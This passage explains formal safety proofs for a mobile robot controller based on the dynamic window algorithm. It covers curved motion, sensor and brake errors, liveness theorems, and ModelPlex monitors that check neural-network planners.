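The model is based on the dynamic window algorithm, which Fox, Burgard and Thrun published in 1997. The algorithm considers pairs of a speed and a turning rate, each of which defines an arc. It discards pairs that the robot can't reach within a short time window or that would not let the robot stop in time. It picks the remaining pair with the best score for progress towards the goal.

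The safety proof leaves out the scoring. If every remaining pair is safe, it doesn't matter which one the algorithm prefers. The controller in the model is

```
ctrl  ≡  (a := −B)
      ∪  (?v = 0; a := 0; ω := 0)
      ∪  (a := A; ω := *; ?(−Ω ≤ ω ≤ Ω);
          r := *; o := (*, *); ?(r ≠ 0 ∧ rω = v ∧ safe))
```

Here ω is the turning rate, Ω is its limit, and "safe" is the distance condition for the chosen definition. The statement o := (*, *) picks an arbitrary obstacle position. The proof covers every choice, including the nearest obstacle, so the model doesn't need to describe how the robot finds it. If no new arc passes the test, the robot can always brake along its current one.

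The proof exposed a gap in the original algorithm, which allows any speed up to √(2BD) at distance D from an obstacle and ignores the robot's reaction time. With a braking deceleration of B = 1 m/s², it allows 1 m/s at half a metre. If the robot keeps that speed for 0.05 seconds before it brakes, it hits the obstacle at 0.32 m/s.

Like the car's envelope, this controller is stricter than necessary because it always tests for full acceleration. A refined version tests the proposed acceleration a instead, with a separate case for a robot that would stop before its next decision. That case requires v²/(−2a) + Vv/(−a) metres of clearance.

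### Curves without sines and cosines

Let h = (h₁, h₂) be a vector of length 1 that points in the robot's direction of travel. On an arc of radius r, the robot moves according to

> p′ = v·h,  v′ = a,  h₁′ = −ωh₂,  h₂′ = ωh₁,  ω′ = a/r

The solution contains sines and cosines, so the proof uses differential invariants instead of the solution. The squared length of h changes at rate 2h₁(−ωh₂) + 2h₂(ωh₁) = 0, so it stays at 1. Neither component of h can then exceed 1 in magnitude, so neither coordinate of the robot can change faster than v. After t seconds, the robot is inside a square that extends v₀t + at²/2 from its starting point in each direction, where v₀ is its initial speed. The robot would cover that same distance on a straight line, so the straight-line formulas also work for curves.

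The controller's test uses the same squares, measuring distance as the larger of the two coordinate differences. An obstacle in a diagonal direction may therefore have to be 0.85 metres away when 0.60 would be enough.

The loss is much greater on tight curves. In an example from Mitsch and colleagues, a robot drives at 4 m/s around a circle with a radius of 0.32 metres. In one second it completes two laps and never gets more than 0.64 metres from its starting point, but the square extends 4 metres. They therefore proved an alternative test, in which the obstacle's distance from the circle must exceed how far the obstacle can move before the robot stops. The robot may choose a curve that passes either test.

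### Errors in sensors and brakes

Mitsch and colleagues extended the passive safety proof to three kinds of error. The examples below start from the passive distance of 1.70 metres.

| Error | Change to the condition | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| position off by up to 0.1 m | add 0.1 m | 1.80 m |
| speed reading off by up to 0.1 m/s | use 1.1 m/s for v | 1.92 m |
| brakes and engine deliver 80% to 100% of the command | replace B with 0.8B, keep A | 2.10 m |

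The last row covers a robot that accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on a slippery patch. All three changes together give 2.47 metres, but Mitsch and colleagues proved the extensions separately, so the combination would need its own proof.

The model with speed errors still assumes that the robot can detect when it has stopped. Passive safety depends on this assumption because it allows contact only when v is exactly 0, so a robot that creeps forward while its sensor reads zero is not passively safe.

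### A robot that never moves

A robot that never moves satisfies all four definitions, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved *liveness*, meaning that their controllers can get the robot to a goal.

In the simplest one, the robot drives along a straight lane towards a waypoint. The theorem combines a diamond (some run enters a region around the waypoint) with a box (no run goes past the region's far end). The region must be longer than V_g·T + V_g²/(2B), where V_g is the highest speed allowed on the approach. At 0.5 m/s, the robot above needs a region longer than 15 centimetres.

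This theorem doesn't exclude a robot that could reach the waypoint but never does. A second version therefore requires the robot to keep making progress, and proves that in every run it is stopped inside the region by a deadline. If the robot starts at rest 5 metres before the region, a deadline of just over 11.05 seconds is enough. That allows half a second to reach 0.5 m/s, 10 seconds to drive, half a second to stop and 0.05 seconds to react.

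Another theorem shows that the robot can cross an intersection while an obstacle crosses its path. It assumes that the obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed, since otherwise the obstacle could stop in the intersection and block the robot forever. Safety also requires an upper limit on the obstacle's speed.

The basic crossing theorem is weak because its diamond only requires that the robot can cross under some behaviour of the obstacle. The version with a deadline uses a box, so it covers every permitted behaviour of the obstacle. Suppose the obstacle is 3 metres before the intersection and moves at 0.5 m/s or faster, while the robot waits 2 metres away on the other road. The obstacle arrives within 6 seconds. The robot then needs 2 seconds at full acceleration plus 0.05 seconds to react, so any deadline above 8.05 seconds works.

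These proofs only partly answer the objection. They use straight-line models, and the waypoint proofs have no obstacles. They don't show that the robot reaches a goal in a crowded room, and no controller could guarantee that, because somebody could keep stepping in its way. A stronger theorem would have to specify how long people may block the robot and how far it may detour.

### Learned planners

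A neural network could replace the scoring, or the entire planner, if a controller monitor checks its proposals. Mitsch and colleagues used ModelPlex to derive such a monitor from the passive safety model. The network would propose an acceleration and a curve. The monitor accepts full braking on the current curve, or standing still if the robot has already stopped. It accepts a new curve only if the turning rate matches the speed and the obstacle is far enough away. It also checks that the obstacle's measured speed is at most V, so it would raise an alarm if someone ran through a space modelled for walkers.

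Checking the network in advance would require it to have few inputs, such as the robot's speed and the relative position of the nearest obstacle. Hundreds of laser scan readings would probably be too many for the exact check in N³V.

The 2016 study reports no runs on a physical robot. The small wheeled robot in the VeriPhy experiment stopped before an obstacle, but it used a simpler envelope for straight-line motion.

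Feng and colleagues tested a shielded learner on a two-dimensional bridge task, though only in simulation. The robot must cross a river without falling in. The definition of safety itself contains an unknown, because the robot doesn't know where the bridge is and therefore where it may cross. With a permitted failure probability of one in ten million per episode, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

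The river doesn't move, so this experiment tests something close to static safety. The highway study by Prebet and colleagues includes moving obstacles, but they stay in one lane, so it doesn't test the two-dimensional conditions for people who may approach from any side.
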